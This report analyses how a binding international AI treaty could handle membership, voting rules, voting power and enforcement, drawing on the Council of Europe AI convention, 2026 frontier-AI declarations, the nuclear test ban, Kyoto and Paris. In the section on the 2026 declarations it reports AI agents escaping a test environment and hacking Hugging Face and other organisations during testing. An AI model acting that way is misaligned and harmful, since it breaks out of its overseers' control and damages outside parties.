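# Voting Rules and Enforcement in a Binding International AI Treaty

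## How states join a treaty, vote under it and enforce it

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. A binding AI treaty would bind the governments whose companies and laboratories develop artificial intelligence. Most of the interest in such a treaty concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Under several proposals, legal limits would start to apply above a set amount of training compute, the calculation used to train a system. The United States and China build the most powerful of these systems, so a treaty without them would not cover the systems it was mainly meant to limit.

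No world legislature can impose such a treaty on states, and no world police force can enforce it. Governments have to consent, and a treaty can fail with a powerful government at three stages. The state may never join. It may join and then find that other members can outvote it, or that it can block everything they propose. Or it may remain a member and break the rules without penalty. Solving the problem at one stage can make another worse, because a right to block decisions may persuade a great power to join and later protect it from any penalty.

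### Joining

The basic rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has never ratified the convention, but Mulligan (2023) reports in *International Law and Agreements* that American courts and the executive branch generally regard it as reflecting customary law on many matters. Customary law is the body of rules that states follow generally and consistently out of a sense of legal obligation. A treaty under the convention may carry any title, such as convention, protocol, charter or agreement, but governments often choose "declaration" because they do not intend to create binding obligations, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

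Negotiators first adopt a text. At an international conference, this takes a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not commit any state to the treaty's substance. States usually sign next. If the treaty also needs ratification, the main legal effect of signing is that a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party. A state agrees to be legally bound when it ratifies the treaty after signing. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that missed the signing can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

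A ratified treaty may still bind nobody, because it must first enter into force. Most multilateral treaties set a threshold for this, which may be a plain number of ratifications or may require certain states to be among the ratifiers. If the text has no such clause, every negotiating state must consent, so a single reluctant state can delay all the others. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years to reach its own threshold, from May 1969 to January 1980. Once in force, a treaty does not lapse merely because departures take the membership back below the threshold, unless its text provides for that.

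A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect on that state. Reservations make it easier to recruit members but also to weaken the treaty's obligations. For instance, a state might accept limits on frontier AI but exempt its military systems. The drafters can forbid reservations altogether, and even if they don't, the Vienna Convention prohibits any reservation that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose.

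Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. An obligation also requires the state's express acceptance in writing. The one exception is a rule that later becomes customary law. If a hundred countries with no frontier developers ratified the treaty, it would therefore put no duty on the United States or China. Members can still change how they deal with outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them chips.

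In the United States, the hardest step is the Senate vote. American law reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that go to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must vote in favour, so 34 opponents can defeat one when all 100 senators are present. The Senate gives its consent by resolution and the president then ratifies, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The Foreign Relations Committee can also block a treaty by declining to act on it, and the treaty then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. A simple majority of senators can attach reservations, which the president must accept in order to ratify. Hathaway (2008), a law professor, cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which had been before the Senate since 1994 but had not won two-thirds support because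 of a small group of determined opponents.

The president can also use an executive agreement, which is binding internationally but doesn't need the Senate's two-thirds vote. Its authority can come from ordinary legislation passed by both houses of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. Executive agreements are the normal route. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. The North American Free Trade Agreement was an executive agreement that Congress approved by legislation.

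Whether an AI treaty could take the same route is open to dispute. Some legal scholars hold that an agreement approved by both houses is a complete substitute for a treaty. In an article that Mulligan cites, John Yoo argued that arms control must go through the Senate while commercial agreements need not, and limits on AI could plausibly count as either. No court has held the two forms fully interchangeable. An agreement resting on the president's powers alone would be weaker still, since it is unclear whether courts would give effect to one that Congress opposed in an area where the president's authority was doubtful. An agreement that bypasses the Senate's treaty process may still need Congress to act, because many international agreements require implementing legislation before American courts can enforce them, and one that limits private AI companies very likely would.

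Governments can also sign non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI as one. Such a text may carry political weight, but a state that ignores it breaks no law.

States can also leave a treaty, either under its exit clause or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw unilaterally only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that leaves lawfully no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. On 7 January 2026, the Trump administration withdrew the United States from more than 60 international agreements and organisations (Nevitt and Patel 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally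 Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Whether a president may end a Senate-approved treaty alone remains unresolved. Congress has tried to prevent this for NATO with a statute that is apparently the first of its kind (Sokol 2026, *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*), but no court precedent directly settles whether the prohibition would hold. Other governments therefore have reason to rely less on an American signature, whichever form it takes.

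### Deciding

Most treaties that need continuing decisions set up a council or assembly of members. The voting rules of these bodies fall into a few types.

| Rule | When a measure takes effect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal voting | Each member has one vote, and more than half the votes are in favour | Half the members |
| Weighted voting | Members have unequal numbers of votes, for example by money paid in or size of economy, and more than half the votes are in favour | Members holding half the votes |
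| Special majority | The votes in favour reach a set share above one half, such as two-thirds or 85% | Any member or group holding more than the remaining share |
| Double majority | A majority is in favour by two counts at once, for example of states and of contributions | Half on either count |
| Chambered voting | Members sit in interest groups, and no group has a majority against | A majority within any one group |
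| Veto | Enough votes are in favour and no veto holder votes against | Any single veto holder |
| Consensus | No member formally objects | Any member prepared to object openly |
| Reverse voting rule | The measure takes effect automatically unless a stated number of votes stops it | Only that stated number |

Existing international bodies combine voting rules. For most matters, the Council of the European Union needs the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member.

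Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) estimates that, after the Second World War, roughly 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Its author calls it a rough note, drawn partly from conversations with language models, and the figures assign a single rule to bodies that use different rules for different decisions. The note also describes a better-supported trade-off, taken from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. A stricter voting rule makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but it also protects states from exploitation, because fewer can be outvoted. States readily join bodies that require unanimity but then struggle to get anything done in them, while powerful states are reluctant to submit to majority voting, which makes decisions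 easier to reach. Smaller organisations and those dealing with security tend to use unanimity, which is an awkward precedent for an AI treaty that may require quick decisions.

A special majority can give a large member an unstated veto. The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), enough to block by itself any decision that needs 85%. The same threshold also lets groups of smaller members block American proposals, as Leech (2002) points out in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*. Leech also cautions against dismissing formal rules in bodies that rarely vote, because members bargain towards consensus knowing who would win a vote.

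The effect of a voting threshold depends on the default, meaning what happens when members cannot agree. Suppose a ten-state council rules on large AI training runs by a two-thirds majority, which takes seven votes. If a run needs the council's approval to start, any four states can block it. If a run may go ahead unless the council forbids it, any four states can protect it. A reverse voting rule makes the penalty the default, so the accused state's allies have to gather the votes to stop it.

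### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. A voting power index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. The usual one is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. *Voting in the European Union* recounts that Lionel Penrose had already worked out the idea in 1946, for a hypothetical distribution of votes in the UN General Assembly.

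*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) calculates the index from every possible coalition, meaning every set of members who might vote yes together. A coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

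Take three states: A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1. A measure needs 51. Three coalitions win:

- A and B, with 99 votes. Neither can reach 51 alone, so both are decisive.
- A and C, with 51 votes. Again both are decisive.
- A, B and C, with 100 votes. If B leaves, 51 votes remain, and if C leaves, 99 remain. If A leaves, only 50 remain and the measure fails, so A alone is decisive.

B and C together fall one vote short. A is therefore decisive three times and B and C once each, for a total of five. This gives A an index of 3/5, or 60%, and B and C 1/5 each, or 20%. B has the same power as C despite having 49 times as many votes.

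If the threshold rises by one vote, to 52, A and C can no longer win together, so C is never decisive and A and B each have 50% of the power. With a threshold of 100, every state is indispensable and each has a third. No state's votes changed in either case. Petróczy's practical point is that negotiators who argue only over the allocation of votes are ignoring the threshold, which also determines power.

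Luxembourg was once in nearly the same position as C in the second case. Leech and Leech, in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972, when its three largest members, West Germany, France and Italy, had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 yes votes. They could not, because they all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no power over decisions by qualified majority in those fourteen years.

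The index is seriously limited because it treats every coalition as equally likely, whereas states have allies. If C always votes with A in the first example, the pair has 51 votes on every question and B never decides anything. For a treaty whose two most important members are rivals with blocs of allies, the index shows how the rules alone affect power, but it is far from enough to forecast actual votes.

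### Enforcing

Parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith, and a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Enforcing that obligation is a separate matter, and the available tools range from mild to severe.

The mildest enforcement measure is reporting. Each state describes its own conduct, a secretariat collects the reports, and other members can question them. Inspection relies instead on outside evidence, normally gathered by the staff of an international agency, or by the rival state's own inspectors in some two-party arms treaties. The most intrusive form is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where another state suspects a violation. The next measure is loss of rights, such as votes, funds or technical help. The members decide on this, often by special majority. The World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy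 Agency, for example, both require a two-thirds vote to suspend a member.

From this point on, enforcement falls mostly to national governments. They can impose trade measures, such as import bans, tariffs or refusals to license exports, sometimes because a treaty obliges them to and sometimes with a treaty body's permission. Broader sanctions, which can freeze assets or cut off finance, come either from the Security Council, acting for all UN members, or from states acting on their own. Force is the last resort. The Security Council can authorise it, and states then supply the troops. Without that authorisation, international law allows a state to use force essentially only in self-defence. The United States and China can each veto Security Council measures against themselves and are among the states best able to impose trade measures and sanctions on others, so these forms of enforcement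 work far better against a small violator than against either of them.

If a treaty contains no penalties of its own, its parties can rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers material breach, chiefly the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties may unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If a breach by one party radically changes the position of every other, any of them may suspend its own obligations.

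An AI treaty would probably fall under that last provision, since one state's secret training run could undercut everyone else's restraint. But the remedy is only that the other states may stop complying. That would deter a state that values the others' restraint more than its own freedom, but would do little against one that expected to win the resulting race. The process is also slow, because a state invoking a breach must normally notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. The convention lets drafters write a stronger remedy into the treaty itself.

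### Four questions for any treaty

Any treaty put forward as a model for AI, and any draft AI treaty, has to answer four questions.

1. **Who had to join?** The entry-into-force threshold gives the formal answer. The practical one depends on which states could defeat the treaty's purpose by staying out.
2. **Who can block a decision?** A state may have an explicit veto, or enough votes to defeat a special majority, or reliable allies in one chamber.
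3. **What is the default on disagreement?** Either the measure lapses or it goes ahead, and the side that the default favours can afford to wait.
4. **What does violation or exit cost?** The two need separate answers, because a state that faces heavy penalties for cheating may be able to leave on a few months' notice and pay nothing.

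## The AI agreements that exist, and which powers are outside them

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use the technology. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day. More than two years later, the convention still binds nobody. In the autumn of 2026, other governments signed two non-binding declarations on frontier AI, but neither the United States nor China signed them.

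### The Council of Europe convention

The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to a legal summary on LexBlog. None of the five has to come from a country with an AI industry. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so it counts towards the five but not towards the three. Because four ratifications were still missing, the waiting period rules out entry into force before February 2027. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed, and their ratifications would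 be enough, together with the EU's, to bring the treaty into force.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article drawing on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons why so few have ratified. Domestic approval can be slow, and governments may worry that a treaty in force would gradually narrow their freedom to regulate while competitors accepted no similar limits. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that the treaty is binding in form but states already get the reputational benefit from signing. The EU could move first because its AI Act already covered much of what the convention requires.

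The Council of Europe's (2024) convention requires parties to keep their AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures on transparency, privacy and discrimination, assess risks, and give people a way to complain. They must also consider whether to ban particular uses. Little of the convention concerns frontier AI specifically, and it sets no limits on training compute or system capabilities.

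The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exclusion matters most for frontier AI, because a company can train a powerful model and use it in its own laboratories long before releasing it. Parties should still exchange information about significant risks that arise in research, but this is a much weaker duty than limiting the research.

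The convention's rules are looser for companies than for governments. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to contractors acting for them. For other private companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice at any time. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU applies the principles through its AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* calls the private-sector clause a "get-out clause". Since private companies build most frontier AI, two states that ratify the convention could have quite different duties to regulate their main developers.

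A Conference of the Parties would supervise the convention. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference could recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes amicably, but according to Portfolio it is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any party can hold them up. The nearest thing to a penalty is a power to restrict a party's participation after it has been expelled from the Council of Europe for seriously violating the Council's founding principles, so a party could ignore its AI obligations without facing that penalty.

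China had no part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and the Council's list of non-members that did includes the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Australia. According to LexBlog, other states can join only with the signatories' unanimous approval, so a single signatory could keep China out if it applied. The United States signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify, since the Trump administration opposes international rules for AI.

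### The declarations of September and November 2026

The two declarations of 2026 responded to a different problem, AI systems hacking organisations during testing. In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 21 September, as leaders arrived for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published.

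The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Call is more cautious than that comparison suggests. It does not say who would belong to the institution or how they would vote, and it includes no penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. It also assumes that verification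 is possible, which some doubt.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Call stayed open for other leaders to endorse. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported it because the risks cross borders and so require international cooperation. His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the General Assembly, suggesting that states consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's approach to climate change.

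cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said the EU and the United States could already use existing law against them, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This is a good argument about American companies, which operate under both jurisdictions, but a weaker one about Chinese developers with little business in the West, and it does not address governments' own military programmes.

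The UN already has two AI bodies that such an institution could build on, though neither can adopt binding rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. The panel released its first thematic brief on the day of the Call, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both the brief and the Call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

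Seven weeks later, on 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed a declaration with ten companies and four civil-society organisations. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had backed the September Call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the published list, which was still open to additions.

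The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and keep them in a public repository. They also promised to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation.

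The US government, the main national authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign the Paris declaration, so how much the declaration requires of them depends largely on Washington. Outside testing of their models does too. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that, until 11 October, the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

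### What Washington wants

The Trump administration has objected to international control of AI and to slowing its development. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." He had also promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

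Instead of international rules, the administration has voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four commitments: each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, form an internal team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Two weeks after the signing, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*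 (December 2026) that the companies had since agreed to have their safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December.

The Accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. The administration therefore seems to object less to rules themselves than to rules that other governments help make.

Being ahead could also be a reason for the opposite policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* observes that a slowdown binding on China too would freeze the race while the United States still led. A government that expected its lead to shrink might find that attractive. Trump evidently does not expect the US lead to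 shrink, or does not believe China would comply.

### What Beijing wants

China supports international governance of AI but has not agreed to slow AI development. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and an important role for the UN. He said every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and criticised "exclusive small circles". That criticism was aimed at Pax Silica, an American effort to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. Beijing also founded its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026.

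The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering. In his essay, he paired the slowdown with tighter export controls and openly wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, so Beijing had some reason to read it as a plan to hold China back. The Brussels Times adds two reasons that the Chinese government would be less likely to state publicly. Chinese models appear to be catching up, and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, so a ceiling agreed now would take effect just as China's advantages were growing.

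Fu's proposal refers to consensus, which would let China support such a framework without risking a rule it disliked. The United States would have the same protection and still rejects the idea, so a right to block decisions may not be enough to bring it in. Washington says it fears the drift that follows once an institution exists, and a veto on formal decisions only partly protects against that.

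### What the two have agreed with each other

On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns. At the summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a hotline to warn each other of high-risk incidents. The United States also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

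The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Without a text, neither side can show what was agreed or that the other has broken the agreement.

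A hotline is still useful, and it suits two rivals well because using it doesn't restrict what either side may do or build.

### Agreement among the willing

Like-minded governments have agreed on frontier AI quickly. The September Call came about two months after the Hugging Face breach, and the Paris declaration followed seven weeks later. The Council of Europe took longer, starting its feasibility work in 2019 and adopting a treaty in May 2024. Any five parties could bring that treaty into force, as long as three were Council members, but only the EU has ratified it. In all three cases, the members could go ahead without the United States and China, and so far they have.

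The Loop doubts that a UN effort would produce a binding treaty, and compares the problem to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which targets nuclear-armed states but has none as members. Drafters can avoid that outcome by naming the states that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, as the nuclear test ban treaty does, but any named state can then block the treaty by not ratifying it.

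## Thresholds for entry into force: the nuclear test ban, Kyoto and Paris

Negotiators who don't want a treaty to take effect without the important states can either name those states or set a threshold that is hard to reach without them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states, all of which must ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, both on climate change, each required ratification by 55 states and by states accounting for 55% of a specified total of greenhouse gas emissions. Paris entered into force in less than a year and Kyoto in a little over seven years, but the test ban has not entered into force after thirty. Other treaties have set easier conditions. Any 65 states could bring the Chemical Weapons Convention into force, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone needed only eleven, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world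 consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

### The test ban's list of 44

The test ban treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Carlson, 2019) explains that key states rejected a simple number of ratifications as the threshold for entry into force because they wanted every state capable of a nuclear test to join first. At the time, that meant the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), plus India, Israel and Pakistan.

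*Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (Johnson 2018) sets out the technical criterion the negotiators used to achieve this aim. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on 18 June 1996, formally took part in that year's session, and appeared in either the International Atomic Energy Agency's table of countries with nuclear power reactors or its table of countries with research reactors. This covered every state that worried the negotiators, but also Bangladesh, Colombia, Peru and Zaire. Carlson counts 35 of the 44 as states that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so were already barred from testing. Requiring their ratifications added little protection and gave 35 more governments the power to hold up the treaty, which Egypt and Iran are still doing.

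Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt argued hardest for a rule of this kind, according to Johnson. Grigory Berdennikov, who led the Russian delegation, said in September 2026 that Russia had wanted the rule because it sought at all costs to avoid being bound while the United States and its closest allies were not, as Lenta.ru's *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* (2026) reported. The United States had also proposed a list, but its version would have let a majority of ratifiers call a conference, once all the nuclear-weapon states had ratified, to decide whether to bring the treaty into force without the remaining listed states. Britain opposed this waiver, and the final text has none.

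By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, the latest being Tonga, according to Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). For almost any other treaty this would be more than enough. The CTBTO (2025), the organisation that the signatories set up to prepare for the treaty, lists nine of the 44 as missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
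- Russia signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

President Clinton signed the treaty for the United States on the day it opened for signature, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999. Approval required a two-thirds majority, and senators voted 51 to 48 against. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

Several of the others are waiting for another state to ratify first. Johnson interviewed officials in Beijing in 2012 and Delhi in 2013, and found that China was waiting for the United States, India was waiting for both, and Pakistan would not join without India. Israel, Egypt and Iran probably make similar calculations about one another. Chinese officials told Johnson that Beijing had considered ratifying first to encourage the Senate, but decided against it because American politicians might accept the concession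 and give nothing in return. They thought Russia had lost leverage this way by ratifying in 2000. The interviews are more than a decade old, but none of these states has ratified since.

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in November 2023, citing the need for parity with the United States. The ban had never entered into force, so Russia was giving up an obligation that had not yet begun, and it faced no formal penalty. States at a 2025 conference on the treaty said they "regret the withdrawal" in a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but took no further action.

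### Testing and monitoring without a treaty in force

Nuclear testing has nevertheless almost stopped. States carried out about 2,000 tests before the treaty and just over ten after it. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has acknowledged an explosive test since 1996, and North Korea carried out the last known one in 2017. The treaty is not the only cause, since the United States, Russia and France had announced moratoriums before it was finished. China is better evidence of the treaty's influence, because it continued to test once or twice a year during the negotiations and stopped when it signed.

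These moratoriums are national policies that governments can end at any time. Carlson notes a dispute over whether the United States, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, has any legal duty not to test. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that he gave the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that later statements by his officials left it unclear whether he meant explosions. Russia says it will not test unless the United States or another country does, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*.

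The treaty's verification system already works, although the treaty is not in force. The system must be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so the signatories created a preparatory commission in November 1996 and have funded it ever since, with $132 million in 2018. Robert Floyd, the commission's head, described the system to Черненко in November 2026, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. The network will have 337 stations and laboratories to detect seismic waves, underwater and low-frequency sound, and radioactive particles, and more than 90% of it is ready. It can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, half the size its designers aimed to detect and about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six North Korean tests. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities a month after revoking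 its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna.

On-site inspections are the main thing missing. They require a vote of the treaty's Executive Council, which will not exist until the treaty is in force, so Floyd's staff can only rehearse them, most recently in Namibia with about 250 experts. Their absence matters most for explosions under 500 tonnes, which the treaty forbids but the network may miss. The United States accuses China of secret tests, which China denies, and inspectors could investigate if both countries had ratified and the treaty were in force. Instead, American scientists set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn to recognise a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

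An AI treaty could copy the test ban by starting monitoring before the treaty enters into force. This would probably be harder, because earthquake sensors can detect tests from another country's territory, while most proposals for monitoring training compute require access to chips or data centres inside the state concerned.

### Kyoto: how Russia came to hold the deciding share

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialised countries only. It needed ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions, Russia for 17.4%, Japan for 8.5% and Germany for 7.4%. No country could therefore block the protocol alone when the negotiators adopted it:

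| Industrialised countries that ratify | Share of 1990 emissions | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| All except Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, just |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries held 63.9% of the emissions counted toward the threshold and could spare just 8.9 points. Russia was the only country with a larger share than that, so it could now decide alone whether the protocol took effect, although neither its share nor the threshold had changed. Voting power shifts in the same way when one member's position is fixed in advance, and here it shifted to the government with the most to gain from delay.

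Russia used its position to bargain with the European Union, which wanted the protocol in force. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in October 2003 the EU had set six conditions for supporting its bid, all about opening up Russia's energy market. At a summit on 21 May 2004, the EU promised to help with the remaining obstacles to membership and President Putin promised to move ahead with Kyoto, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. Putin openly linked the two, saying that EU concessions on the WTO "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol", as quoted in BuildingGreen's *Russia Tentatively Commits to Kyoto* (2004).

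The lower house of the Russian parliament approved the protocol that October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house by 139 to 1. RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004) cites the Russian analyst Boris Makarenko, who claimed that the EU had agreed in advance to drop its complaints about cheap Russian energy in return. This is one analyst's account of a private deal, but it fits the public statements and the timing. Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005, ninety days after Russia delivered its ratification. Russia did not join the WTO until 2012.

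Russia also gave up very little. Its Kyoto limit was 100% of its 1990 emissions, and its economy had shrunk so much since the Soviet collapse that its emissions were already far below that level. It could sell the unused allowance to countries that exceeded their own limits, and Bellona, an environmental group, reported interest from Canada, Japan and EU states. Putin's economic adviser Andrei Illarionov still opposed ratification, arguing that the protocol would stop Russia from doubling its economy by 2010.

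The percentage rule let the Kyoto Protocol enter into force without the United States, which a list of required countries like the test ban's would have prevented. Members then had to meet their limits while the largest emitter among the developed countries had none, the situation Russia's negotiators had tried to prevent with the test ban. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011, a year before the first commitment period ended, and faced no penalty.

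### Paris: a fast start and two American exits

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Like Kyoto, it required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but the percentage now referred to the whole world's emissions. The largest shares were China's, at about 20%, and the United States', at about 18%, so no state could block the agreement alone. The two countries joined together on 3 September 2016, which supplied well over half of the required share. The EU and several of its members took the total past 55% a month later.

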